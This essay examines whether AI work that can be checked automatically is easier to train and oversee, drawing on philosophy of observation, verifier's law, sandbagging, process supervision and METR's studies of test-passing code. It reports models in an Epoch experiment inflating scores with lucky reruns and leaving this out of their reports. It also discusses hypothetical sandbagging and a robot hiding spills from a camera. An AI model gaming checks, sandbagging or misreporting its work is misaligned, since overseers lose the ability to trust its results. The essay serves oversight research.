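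Ian Hacking also used microscopic grids to argue that we can trust what microscopes show. The makers draw a large lettered grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result. Any kind of microscope then shows the letters that somebody drew at full size. Van Fraassen replied that "we made it that way" assumes the shrinking worked, which is the point in dispute. He also denied that agreement between instruments must have a true explanation, and used rainbows to show how a shared observation can mislead. Many people see a rainbow at once and cameras record it, but there is no coloured arch in the sky, and each observer sees it in a different place.

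Hacking's argument is more useful to an overseer, who has to act on a reading and so needs to know whether to trust the instrument, but can leave the metaphysics open. However, his argument works only to the extent that the instruments would fail in different ways. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Microscopes that use unrelated physics share fewer weaknesses, though all of them would show damage done while preparing the specimen. Similarly, a second kitchen scale can expose a fault in the first, but both will read too high if the robot's gripper is pressing on the cup, so looking from the side would be a better second check.

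### What an observation takes for granted

Philosophers call an observation **theory-laden** when it depends on assumptions about how the world works. A nurse who takes a patient's temperature assumes that the thermometer responds to heat in a known way and that she has used it properly. If either assumption is false, the number on the display doesn't indicate the patient's temperature.

Expectations can also affect what people see. In 1875 Arthur Worthington studied falling drops of liquid by lighting them with a flash and drawing what he saw. His drawings showed neat, symmetrical splashes. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. He went back to his old drawings and found that he had recorded some lopsided splashes but dismissed them as accidents. *Theory Dependence and Observation* points out that expertise can also help, since a radiologist may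 see a tumour on an X-ray that a non-expert would miss.

Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that even if every observation rests on theory, testing a theory by observation is not circular when the theory behind the observation is independent of the theory under test. For example, a balance used to weigh what a robot pours depends on mechanics, not on any claim about how well the robot pours.

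Simple readings also tend to remain accepted when theories change. The chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what burning is, and Priestley did not believe in oxygen. But when they tested gases by the same method, they reported the same water levels in the tube. Hacking describes a more recent case in which physicists reversed their account of how a type of microscope forms images of molecules but still trusted the images.

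The more an observer reports, the more they have to assume. Someone watching a robot pour liquid into a cup on a scale could report that the display went up by 20, that the cup gained 20 grams, or that the robot poured 20 grams of water. The first report assumes very little. The second assumes that the scale is accurate and nothing else is touching it, and the third also assumes that the liquid is water. People can agree on a reading and still disagree about what it indicates, as chemists did over X-ray diffraction readings from an autonomous laboratory.

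### Data and phenomena

In *Saving the Phenomena*, Bogen and Woodward (1988) challenged the widely shared view that scientific theories predict and explain facts about what people can observe. They separated **data**, the individual records that an experiment produces, from **phenomena**, the stable facts that scientists infer from them. One phenomenon is that lead melts at about 327.5 °C. Thermometer readings in melting lead scatter around that figure for many reasons, and no theory of metals could predict each reading. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his data reflected where he placed his electrodes, the slow decay of the nerve, and the heavy footsteps of his teacher A. V. Hill on the stairs outside.

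On this account, people observe the data but usually cannot observe the phenomenon. Bogen and Woodward took this to count against constructive empiricism, though Apel argues that it does not. Either way, the distinction fits how people judge an AI system. When a robot pours a liquid, each reading taken afterward is a piece of data. "This robot usually pours within 10% of the requested amount" is a phenomenon, which somebody has to infer from many readings after deciding which ones to correct or leave out.

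Those decisions can go wrong even when the readings contain no errors. In 1912, while measuring the charge of the electron, Robert Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. When the charge he calculated did not match his other results, he wrote "Won't work" and left the drop out, and he never published a reason. An AI system that runs its own experiments could discard results in the same way. An overseer who receives only the remaining data might check every number and find nothing wrong, so the record needs to include the discarded runs and the reasons for discarding them.

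### The experimenter's regress

The sociologist Harry Collins described a harder problem in his 1985 book *Changing Order*. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves, faint ripples in space, using large aluminium bars. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists needed to know which detectors worked. A working detector would give the right result, but they needed a working detector to find out whether the right result was a signal or no signal. Collins called this circle the **experimenter's regress**. He argued that experiments alone could not break it, and that physicists settled the matter partly by judging one another's competence and credibility.

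A test with a known answer can sometimes show whether observers are reliable. Hans Pettersson's assistants watched a screen for faint flashes from particles and reported them for elements where Ernest Rutherford's team saw none. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated the normal set-up with one in which no particle could reach the screen. The assistants reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. Because Chadwick knew there should be no flashes from particles on the blocked screen, he could tell that the assistants' reports were unreliable without knowing which elements gave off particles.

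Physicists now detect gravitational waves with far more sensitive instruments, but their method is still partly circular. They use models based on general relativity to extract signals from violent events, such as colliding black holes, where that theory has had little testing. Two of their checks are partial oracles, meaning tests that can reveal some errors but cannot confirm that a result is correct. One, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to subtract the modelled signal and see whether the remainder looks like ordinary noise. The other is to analyse the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal separately and compare the results.

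The owner of a kitchen scale can escape the regress by weighing an object of known weight. The regress is harder to escape when people judge research proposals. A good judge picks the better proposal, but when experts disagree about which is better, there is often no independent answer to test them against.

### Observable, observed and cheap to check

Van Fraassen's line does not separate the facts that are easy to check from those that are hard.

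| Fact | Could people perceive it unaided? | What a check takes now |
|---|---|---|
| There is water on the table | Yes | A glance |
| What a *Tyrannosaurus* sounded like | Yes, if one were present | No direct check is possible |
| The voltage of a battery | No | A second with a voltmeter |
| The mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle | No | A particle collider and years of work |

A living dinosaur is observable by Bas van Fraassen's definition, because anyone standing near one would see and hear it. That doesn't help somebody who has to check an AI system's reconstruction of its call from fossils. A voltage is unobservable by the same definition, yet an electrician can check a battery faster than she could count the screws in a jar. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz measured the speed of nerve signals, although the times were too short for anyone to perceive. He used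 a current that deflected a needle further the longer it flowed, and calculated the time from the deflection.

Nobody has to perceive the reading, either. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend suggested that scientists could test a theory just as well against the output of measuring equipment as against human perceptions. Automatic training relies on something similar when a program scores millions of answers that no person reads. Overseers need a physical check to connect the fact to the record dependably and to fit their budget. People's senses matter mainly when somebody has to find out whether that connection still holds, for example by noticing the gripper resting on the scale.

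The difference between observable and observed affects what an overseer should reward. Dellsén retells Rosen's example of an archaeologist whose theory fits every Etruscan urn found so far. Only she may dig the last unexplored patch of ground, and she can also destroy it. If her theory only had to fit the observed urns, she could guarantee its success by destroying the site. She has a reason to dig if the theory must also fit any buried urns, which are observable even though no one has observed them yet.

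When an AI system's score depends on the failures that somebody finds, it can improve the score by failing less often or by making its failures harder to find. For example, a robot that loses points only for spills that a camera records would score as well by spilling behind the cup, out of the camera's view, as by keeping the table dry.

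## The case for automating tasks whose results can be checked

### Verifier's law

Wei published his argument in July 2025 and called its conclusion **verifier's law**. It has two parts: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His reasoning is short. Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, so anyone who can check solutions can build a training environment, and a model learns most when it gets many informative scores quickly. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties:

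- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** a check takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** a developer can check many solutions at the same time.
- **Low noise:** the verdict closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- **Continuous reward:** the check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

His best example comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, tests them automatically and builds on the best. It works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check in a fraction of a second whether any of the 11 overlap or stick out, and it can test thousands of arrangements in parallel. Users can then compare valid arrangements by the side length of the outer hexagon, and nobody disputes that smaller is better. One good arrangement is useful on its own, so they can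 accept it without predicting how the system will perform on other packing problems or in future.

Most benchmarks lack the last property, because each answer either passes or fails. Wei replies that averaging over many questions produces a graded score, so a model that solves 73 questions out of 100 beats one that solves 70. Averaging doesn't help with a single hard problem on which every attempt scores zero. DeepSeek's training method had the same limit when all 16 answers to a question were wrong.

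The law is only a rough generalization, because verifiability has no unit of measurement and "proportional" can therefore only describe a trend. It also gives no date by which AI will solve these tasks, although Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve the solvable problems that have all five properties.

Wei's main evidence is that most benchmarks researchers have proposed are easy to verify, and AI has so far solved them. But he also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, so we can't conclude from this record that verifiability made the difference.

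In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models harder-to-grade tasks from their research institute, Epoch AI, including graphic design and planning research projects. They applied the standards they expect of human work, and the best models averaged 65%. A colleague had earlier tried AI on his own tasks, and it failed all of them. The two exercises are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that AI is also improving at work with no automatic check.

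### What practice requires

In his November 2025 post *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reached a similar conclusion from the history of computing. In the 1980s, the jobs most exposed to computers were those a programmer could specify as a series of steps, such as bookkeeping. With machine learning, the developer supplies an objective instead of the steps, and training searches for a program that meets it. Karpathy argues that a job's exposure now depends on whether an AI can practise it. Practice requires an environment that is *resettable* (the AI can start a new attempt), *efficient* (it can make many attempts) and *rewardable* (an automatic process can score each one).

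Ease of resetting also matters for work with physical or social consequences, though it is not on Wei's list. A program can restore a chessboard instantly, but somebody has to refill the jug after each pour, and a company cannot return to its state before a failed merger.

Karpathy uses verifiability to explain why AI's abilities are so uneven. His example, which Dubach repeats in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, is that models excellent at code and mathematics can advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to get there too. Karpathy later added an economic reason: developers favour training on tasks that will bring in revenue. Models can therefore remain poor at a task that is easy to check if nobody has paid to train them on it.

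Liam Fedus and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, the founders of Periodic Labs, want to bring this kind of practice to physical science. In *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, they describe using a laboratory in place of the programs that grade mathematics and code. Robots will mix powders and heat them in a furnace, instruments will measure the product, and the measurements will become the reward. The AI can also run simulations, but the experimental result overrides the simulation when the two disagree.

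The founders give two reasons for not relying on published papers. One of their engineers found that reported values for a single physical property spanned many orders of magnitude, and a model trained on those values could at best reproduce the spread. Scientists also rarely publish negative results, so a model trained on papers gets few examples of failure. The founders' main measure is the highest temperature at which one of their materials superconducts at ordinary pressure. The record is about 135 kelvin, or −138 °C. Cubuk argues that this kind of signal is hard to hack because it comes from the material itself.

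A powder laboratory meets two of Karpathy's conditions, because a robot can start again with fresh powder and an instrument can score the result. The difficulty is efficiency, since a laboratory testing 100 samples a day would need more than 130 years to score as many attempts as DeepSeek's first reasoning model made in training. Periodic Labs' approach therefore depends on learning much more from each experiment, or on simulations accurate enough to do most of the scoring.

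### Learning a task and noticing failure

People who favour handing checkable tasks to AI usually argue both that AI learns these tasks fastest, which is a claim about training, and that people can tell when AI fails at them, which is a claim about oversight.

A check can catch mistakes without being fast enough to train a model, and vice versa. A clinical trial can expose a useless drug but takes years, so no model can practise on clinical trials. A reward model built from human preferences can score answers fast enough for training, but if it gives a high score to a persuasive wrong answer, perhaps nobody will notice the mistake.

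The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined how useful it is to check results when a model may be **sandbagging**, or deliberately performing below its ability. In his example, borrowed from the researcher Carl Shulman, a computer's owner asks a model to make a blue banana appear on the screen, which is possible only by hacking the computer. She doesn't know how to hack it, but she can see whether the banana is there. If she asks for ideas for AI safety research instead, the model could withhold its best ideas and she might never know. She could train it to produce ideas that look good to her, but those ideas may not work.

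A screen without a banana shows that the model failed, but not whether it could have succeeded. Carlsmith therefore considers a stronger hypothesis, that if a model can do a task and people can check the result, ordinary training will nearly always get the model to do it. The argument for this is that the model already has the ability, and the check provides a signal that can draw it out. The main objection is that training can only reinforce successes that occur. If the model never hacks the computer successfully and the owner can't demonstrate how, she has nothing to reward.

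Even then, holding back could be risky for the model. It may not know which tasks people can already do, and if they can do this one, they can train it on demonstrations and change it in ways it wants to avoid. Carlsmith was unsure whether the hypothesis is true, and he noted that this last protection comes from the model's uncertainty rather than the power of training. So a check is more useful for getting work done than for ruling out danger. If the banana appears, the owner knows the computer has been hacked, but she can't conclude that the model is harmless if it doesn't.

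### Which tasks have cheap checks

Some tasks are cheap to check because of their mathematical structure. To check a finished Sudoku, a program looks at 27 rows, columns and boxes and confirms that each contains the digits 1 to 9. To solve one, it may have to search through a great many possibilities. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested language models as checkers of answers that they or other models had written. Checking brought larger gains on Sudoku and on a logic puzzle with the same structure than on tasks such as multiplying matrices. (Freivalds's test does provide a shortcut for matrices, but it saves far less than the difference between solving a large Sudoku and checking it.)

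Models were also generally better at checking the kinds of tasks they were better at solving, so their verdicts are likely to be least reliable on the tasks where overseers most need help.

Other tasks lack a dependable check because people want different things. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that when people disagree about what counts as a good answer, no checker that always gives the same verdict on the same answer can be perfectly accurate. If 70 out of 100 clients would accept a logo and 30 would reject it, either verdict is wrong for some of them. Better engineering therefore can't make such a checker perfectly accurate on tasks that fail Wei's requirement that everyone agree on what is good.

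*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sorts the checks available to AI systems that do research into eight ranked tiers. The ranking depends on whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and how hard it is for the AI to get a pass without earning it.

| Tier | Check | Where people use it | How a bad result can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Formal proof checker | Theorem proving | The formal statement differs from the intended one |
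| II | Executable tests | Programming | The tests miss the faulty case |
| III | Physical measurement or simulation | Robot laboratories | The number is right for the wrong reason |
| IV | Cited sources | Literature reviews | The source is real but doesn't support the conclusion |
| V | Proxy or learned scorer | Automated research loops | The answer exploits a flaw in the scorer |
| VI | Expert judgement | People working with AI | The answer misleads the expert |
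| VII | Agreement among AI agents, or their logs | Teams of agents | The agents share a mistake |
| VIII | A model's own opinion | Models that grade answers | The model favours long answers or its own |

The order is a rough guide, because checks within a tier vary widely. A kitchen scale (tier III) is better evidence about a pour than three careless tests (tier II) are about a program. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for coding agents, *Veritas* (2026) compared the official tests with checks written by AI. Those checks mainly erred by rejecting correct solutions, while the official tests more often accepted wrong ones.

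The most doubtful part of the ladder is that it ranks learned scorers above human experts. Ding and colleagues point out that an AI can mislead an expert, but a scorer trained on experts' preferences can inherit the experts' mistakes and add its own.

Most AI research agents rely on the lower half of the ladder. Code was available for 83% of the 24 working systems in the survey, but the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run were available for only 38%.

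A single system can also make claims that belong on different tiers. In one of the survey's examples, an AI operates telescopes. Follow-up observations test its decision about where to point (tier III), but nothing in the loop tests its interpretation of a spectrum (tier VI or below). A chip-design system may submit its circuit to a hidden test (tier II) while another model judges how the layout looks (tier VIII). A program can confirm that an equation predicts new measurements well, but the equation may still not be the true physical law. Ding and colleagues warn that people tend to extend the credibility of the best-checked claim to the others. An overseer should ask what checked each claim.

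### Ten tasks compared

The ladder leaves out cost and time, which matter a great deal in Wei's and Karpathy's accounts. The table below rates the usual check for ten tasks on five features. *Cost* is the money and labour for one check, and *delay* is the wait for a verdict. *Noise* is how much chance or the choice of judge affects the verdict, *coverage* is the share of what people want that the check measures, and *independence* is how hard it is for the AI to influence the verdict without doing the work. The ratings are rough judgements, and particular cases will differ.

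| Task | Usual check | Cost | Delay | Noise | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Proof checker | Very low | Seconds to hours | None | Nearly complete | High |
| Fix a software bug | Test suite | Low | Minutes | Low | Partial | High if the AI can't see or edit the tests |
| Lay out a chip | Simulation and design rules | Moderate | Hours or days | Low | Partial | High |
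| Pour 20 g of water | Kitchen scale | Very low | Seconds | Low | Partial (misses spills) | High |
| Make a new material | Laboratory measurements | Moderate | Hours or days | Moderate | Partial | High for readings, lower for their interpretation |
| Forecast tomorrow's weather | Observations the next day | Low | A day | Moderate | High | High |
| Choose a drug for a disease | Clinical trial | Very high | Years | Moderate | Partial (may miss rare harms) | High |
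| Give legal advice | Review by a lawyer | High | Hours or days | Moderate | Partial | Moderate |
| Set a company's strategy | Later results | Very high | Years | Very high | Partial | Moderate |
| Judge research proposals | Panel of experts | High | Days | High | Unknown | Moderate |

Physical tasks appear near both ends of the table. The scale and the clinical trial both measure an outcome in the world, and an AI would struggle to influence either one if the measurement is run honestly. But the trial costs more and takes longer to produce a result.

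Delay also matters less when a system can be tested on past cases. A developer can score a weather model immediately on past days that it did not see in training, rather than waiting to see whether tomorrow's forecast is right. A trial of a new drug has no such record. As Ding and colleagues note, systems that predict a trial's outcome can offer reasons for their predictions, but nobody can check those predictions against the result until somebody runs the trial.

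Noise also increases the number of cases an overseer needs. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good. Over a thousand days with that forecast, it should rain on about 700. A company that picks a strategy every five years will never collect enough cases to judge its adviser this way.

Legal advice has to be more than plausible. A client may follow bad advice for years without a dispute to expose it, and any eventual court ruling covers only the facts of one case. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that law demands provable guarantees, and proposes having a language model draft an analysis and a formal verifier accept or reject each step. Until lawyers have such a verifier, another lawyer must spend time checking the analysis.

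People still have work to do even when results are easy to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models human effort as depending on how easy the work is to verify and how much of it is new. In this model, easy verification lowers the effort per unit of work, but as long as some of the work is new, total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the task. A project ten times larger needs ten times as much human effort, even though a good test suite reduces the effort at both sizes. This result follows from the model's assumptions rather than from measurements, but it is a reason not to expect checks to eliminate supervision.

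### Machine-checked mathematics

The strongest evidence that checkable results make AI tasks easier to oversee comes from mathematics. Lean is a programming language for proofs. An author writes a theorem and every step of its proof, and a program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from fixed rules. Someone who runs the kernel doesn't have to understand the proof or trust its author.

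On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's AI, Claude, had helped find it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about 590 days to read at one line per second for eight hours a day.

Other people confirmed the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged the checks he ran on the day of the release. All 175,187 files compiled without errors, and an independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

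The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the result. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), four things had to be true:

1. The formal statement had to express the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The proof had to compile. Dozens of people reported that it did, and they all obtained the same exported file.
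3. The theorem proved had to be the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical.
4. The proof had to be valid. Lean's own kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

Sutherland ran his checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so related AI systems helped both to find the proof and to check it. The evidence that the proof is correct came from the kernels, which anyone who doubted Sutherland's log could run again. If the evidence were Claude's opinion of the proof, the use of related systems would be a serious weakness. The kernels could in principle share a fault, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did, but it would matter here only if it made all of them accept an error in this particular proof.

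Some results can be checked without Lean. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Alpöge and the model Claude Fable found earlier that year. The conjecture is that a function built from polynomials can always be reversed by another such function if a certain determinant is a non-zero constant. A sceptic can test a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output.

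Proof checkers also fit the claim about training. Ding and colleagues describe developers who reward a model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, and systems that generate conjectures, try to prove them and learn from the ones they prove. The kernel checks proofs reliably however many times the model tries, so theorem proving is close to the ideal case for Wei's law.

But mathematicians care about more than correctness. Submissions in combinatorics to the preprint server arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, and METR found it difficult to measure the value of the additional work. A proof checker could confirm thousands of new theorems a month, but mathematicians would still have to decide which ones to read.

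### A measurable task that models failed

If a reliable score were enough for AI to do a task well, AI should also do well at research with numerical results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment by Epoch AI that tested this. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a way of training language models that would beat a strong existing method. The researchers compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI, to test its ideas and measure the results.

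On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. It also slowed training, and with equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seemed to come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. People had already solved the task, and its result was measurable.

A defender of verifier's law can reply that Epoch AI did not train the models on this task. The first half of the law concerns what AI can learn from millions of scored attempts, but these models had only a limited number of experiments. If each experiment used 30 GPU-hours, the budget would have allowed 100. The scores were also noisy enough that repeating a nearly identical run could produce a better score. On this reading, the task was measurable but too slow and noisy to meet Wei's criteria.

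That reply is fair, but it narrows the law considerably. Many valuable tasks, including most laboratory science, end in a slow or noisy measurement. A score also helps only to choose between ideas somebody has already had. When the company Prime Intellect gave newer models a measurable training-speed task, none of them produced a fundamentally new method. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a similar pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People's deep contributions included a new training algorithm called Muon, which cut the time by 21%.

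Agents had the same trouble where no simple score existed. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. Since agents struggled with both kinds of research, the lack of a way to check results can't be the whole explanation for their difficulty.

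A lack of ideas isn't the whole explanation either. Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Neither matched the original result, though Astra got the highest score among the models tested by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several disappointing experiments.

AI agents have done better on other research with measurable results. Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures that benchmarks can score, such as deception, and their best method for addressing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. *A-Evolve-Training* describes a system that trained a model for a public reasoning contest without human help. The model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

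Public records of discovery are just as mixed. METR found that reported security flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 39 by early August 2026, and that AI had found at least 18 of the 39. But it saw no clear acceleration across seven measurable optimisation problems, including chess software and data compression. METR suggests this might depend on how much people spend on each problem, how well it suits language models and how much companies keep secret. Easy measurement makes fast progress possible, but forecasters can't use it alone to predict which measurable problems AI will solve next.

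Epoch AI's experiment also complicates the claim that failures are easy to see. Both models repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also made old methods sound new. The researchers examined the runs and the notes to find out how little the models had achieved, and this took much more work than reading the final score.

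## The case that passing a check is not doing the task

Epoch AI's researchers knew where to look for the inflated scores. Critics of verifier's law think people often don't know where to look for flaws, so training an AI to pass a check doesn't teach it to avoid the ones nobody thought to test for.

### Flaws that buyers don't notice

In the 2024 post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argues this using his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator as examples. He thinks that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and that he would happily have paid to remove. Because he didn't notice these flaws in the shop, they didn't affect what he bought, and the manufacturer had no reason to fix them.

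His main example is a portable air conditioner with one hose. The machine takes in room air and moves heat from one part of it to the rest, then blows the cooled air back into the room and the heated air out of the window through the hose. Outdoor air leaks in through gaps to replace the air that left, and on a hot day that air is warm. A second hose would let the machine draw the air it heats from outside, so much less warm air would leak in. Wentworth writes in *Preregistration* that people notice the cool air at the vent but don't blame the machine for warm air that enters elsewhere.

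Wentworth is mainly concerned about delegating AI safety work to AI systems. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, expects people to delegate much of this work, but Wentworth thinks the results would tend to have flaws that the people relying on them can't see. He thinks the main obstacle is that people don't fully understand what they want or what to pay attention to. He thinks delegation has some chance of working but doesn't expect it to usually work.

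Several people, including Christiano, replied that one-hose machines work fine and are typically only 20 to 30% less efficient. Wentworth then tested his own machine, using about a dozen thermometers and a second hose made of cardboard. He published a prediction beforehand that the gap between outdoor and indoor temperature would be at least 50% larger with two hoses. Christiano predicted 33 to 43%. According to *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, the gap grew by only 10% with the fan on low and 19% on high, so both predictions were too high.

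The control test suggested why. With the machine off, the room was still 7.3 °C cooler than outdoors, perhaps because the neighbouring rooms were cool. So most of the indoor-outdoor difference Wentworth had chosen to measure came from something other than the air conditioner. When he compared the room with its temperature in the control test, one hose had cooled it by 1.4 °C and two hoses by 2.8 °C. That fits his original guess of a twofold difference, but he chose this comparison after seeing the data and told readers to be suspicious of it.

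Wentworth's experiment gives his argument some support he hadn't planned, because he knew which flaw he was looking for and had instruments, yet still chose a measure that mostly missed it. But one commenter pointed out that the one-hose machine had brought the room down to about 19 °C when it was about 30 °C outside, which is all most buyers want. Wentworth still thinks informed buyers would pay for a second hose, since a hose costs about $20 and the machine $300 to $500. Even if he is right, one product isn't enough to establish how common such flaws are, and he accepts that testing the general claim would mean researching many products in depth.

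### Easier is not the same as easy

In his post, Wentworth treats Christiano as believing that verification is generally easy. Commenters objected that Christiano makes only the weaker claim that checking a piece of work is usually easier than producing it. People often confuse these two claims.

Suppose a refrigerator takes 10,000 hours to design, and an expert could find its flaws in 100. Checking is then a hundred times easier than designing, but a buyer who spends an hour reading reviews will still miss most of the flaws. She is nonetheless far better off than if she had tried to build one herself, so delegation can be worthwhile even when the buyer can't check the work thoroughly.

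It then matters how much harm the missed flaws do. A refrigerator that wastes electricity still keeps food cold, but a missed flaw in the safety research behind a very capable AI system could be much more serious, and it might be impossible to correct afterward.

One commenter thought most hard-to-check work is not especially dangerous. A code reviewer who can't follow a change can reject it or ask for something simpler. The dangerous case is a change she is wrongly confident about, which the commenter expected to be rare with a good reviewer. This argument is reassuring about honest mistakes, but less so about a system trained on reviewers' approval, because that training rewards the mistakes reviewers don't notice.

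Other commenters doubted even the weaker claim. A programmer writing code can stick to techniques she understands, but a reviewer has to understand whatever techniques the programmer used. Wentworth adds that formal verification doesn't remove the problem, because specifying exactly what he wants from a program can take as much work as writing it.

He also describes a product that works only if 100 workers each do their part correctly. It fails at launch, and everyone can see that it failed, but the worker who built one connector can't tell from the failure whether her connector was good. An obvious result can therefore be a poor check on any one contribution.

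### Judging the steps instead of the result

If work can look good without being good, an overseer could judge how the AI did it. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, argued for this in 2022. **Outcome-based supervision** trains a system on its final results. **Process-based supervision** divides the task into steps that people understand and judges whether each step was sound.

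People already trust some work because they understand how it is done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and the parts, although nobody had watched it happen. For AI, Ought gives the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help her. The system could search for studies, discard those on people unlike her or without a randomised comparison, and summarise the rest. She can check each step today, whereas her health would take months to respond and might change for other reasons.

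Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that the approach works on tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to train on, such as forecasting the long-term consequences of a vaccine. They also argue that it avoids rewarding a system for scoring high on some measure of success. It might be easier for a very capable system to raise that score by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing what people wanted.

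They admit that the approach has a drawback. A developer can almost always improve a system's score on any single metric by training the whole system on it. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way replaced more structured ones.

If people approve only the steps they recognise as sound, their judgement also limits training, which can't favour a good step they don't understand. The program MuZero learned Go, chess and shogi from the results of its own games and reached expert level without human examples. A teacher who rewarded only the moves she understood would have discouraged any good move she couldn't explain. But the limit applies to each step, so a long chain of steps she can follow may still lead somewhere she couldn't have reached alone. AI tools may also help her judge more of the steps.

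Judging every step by hand is slow, so developers train *process reward models* to do it. These can be fooled too, so supervising the process can create an incentive to fake the steps, although it removes the incentive to fake the result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checks, describes one experiment in which 43% of the reward that a model had gained in training disappeared when researchers rephrased its answers. Much of what the model had learned was a style that the checker scored highly. In another experiment, a small model trained on a process reward model's scores went from solving 71% of a set of school mathematics problems to 31%.

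### Code that passes the tests

Programming should be a favourable case for verifier's law, and researchers can compare the results of automatic checks with the judgement of people who have to work with the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its submissions passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 submissions in detail, including four that had passed, and found none that the project could use without changes. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so the model had probably saved some work, but much less than if the passing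 submissions had been ready to use.

That was a small sample, and the reviewers did not run the projects. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. The changes came from five models and covered 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real requests to fix software. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

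The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline, so a model would get an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers approved 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' scores from maintainers were 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests.

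Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or that broke something else. The 68% baseline shows that maintainers' verdicts vary, but a gap remains after adjusting for it, so fussiness alone doesn't explain the rejections. The better defence of automatic tests is that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests that recent models speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025, so code can fall short of a maintainer's standards and still be useful.

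Tests can also reject good work. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, this happens partly because programmers write tests to confirm one particular change. METR looked for this error in a small sample of AI changes that had failed the tests and found it on only one of 27 issues.

A test can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes code changes that follow the request, match the local style and pass every test, but that an expert in the subject recognises as breaking a policy. Suppose a shop's staff know never to refund a gift card in cash, but the rule isn't in the code or the tests. An AI that fixes a fault in the refund system by making it refund everyone in cash would pass the tests and break the rule.

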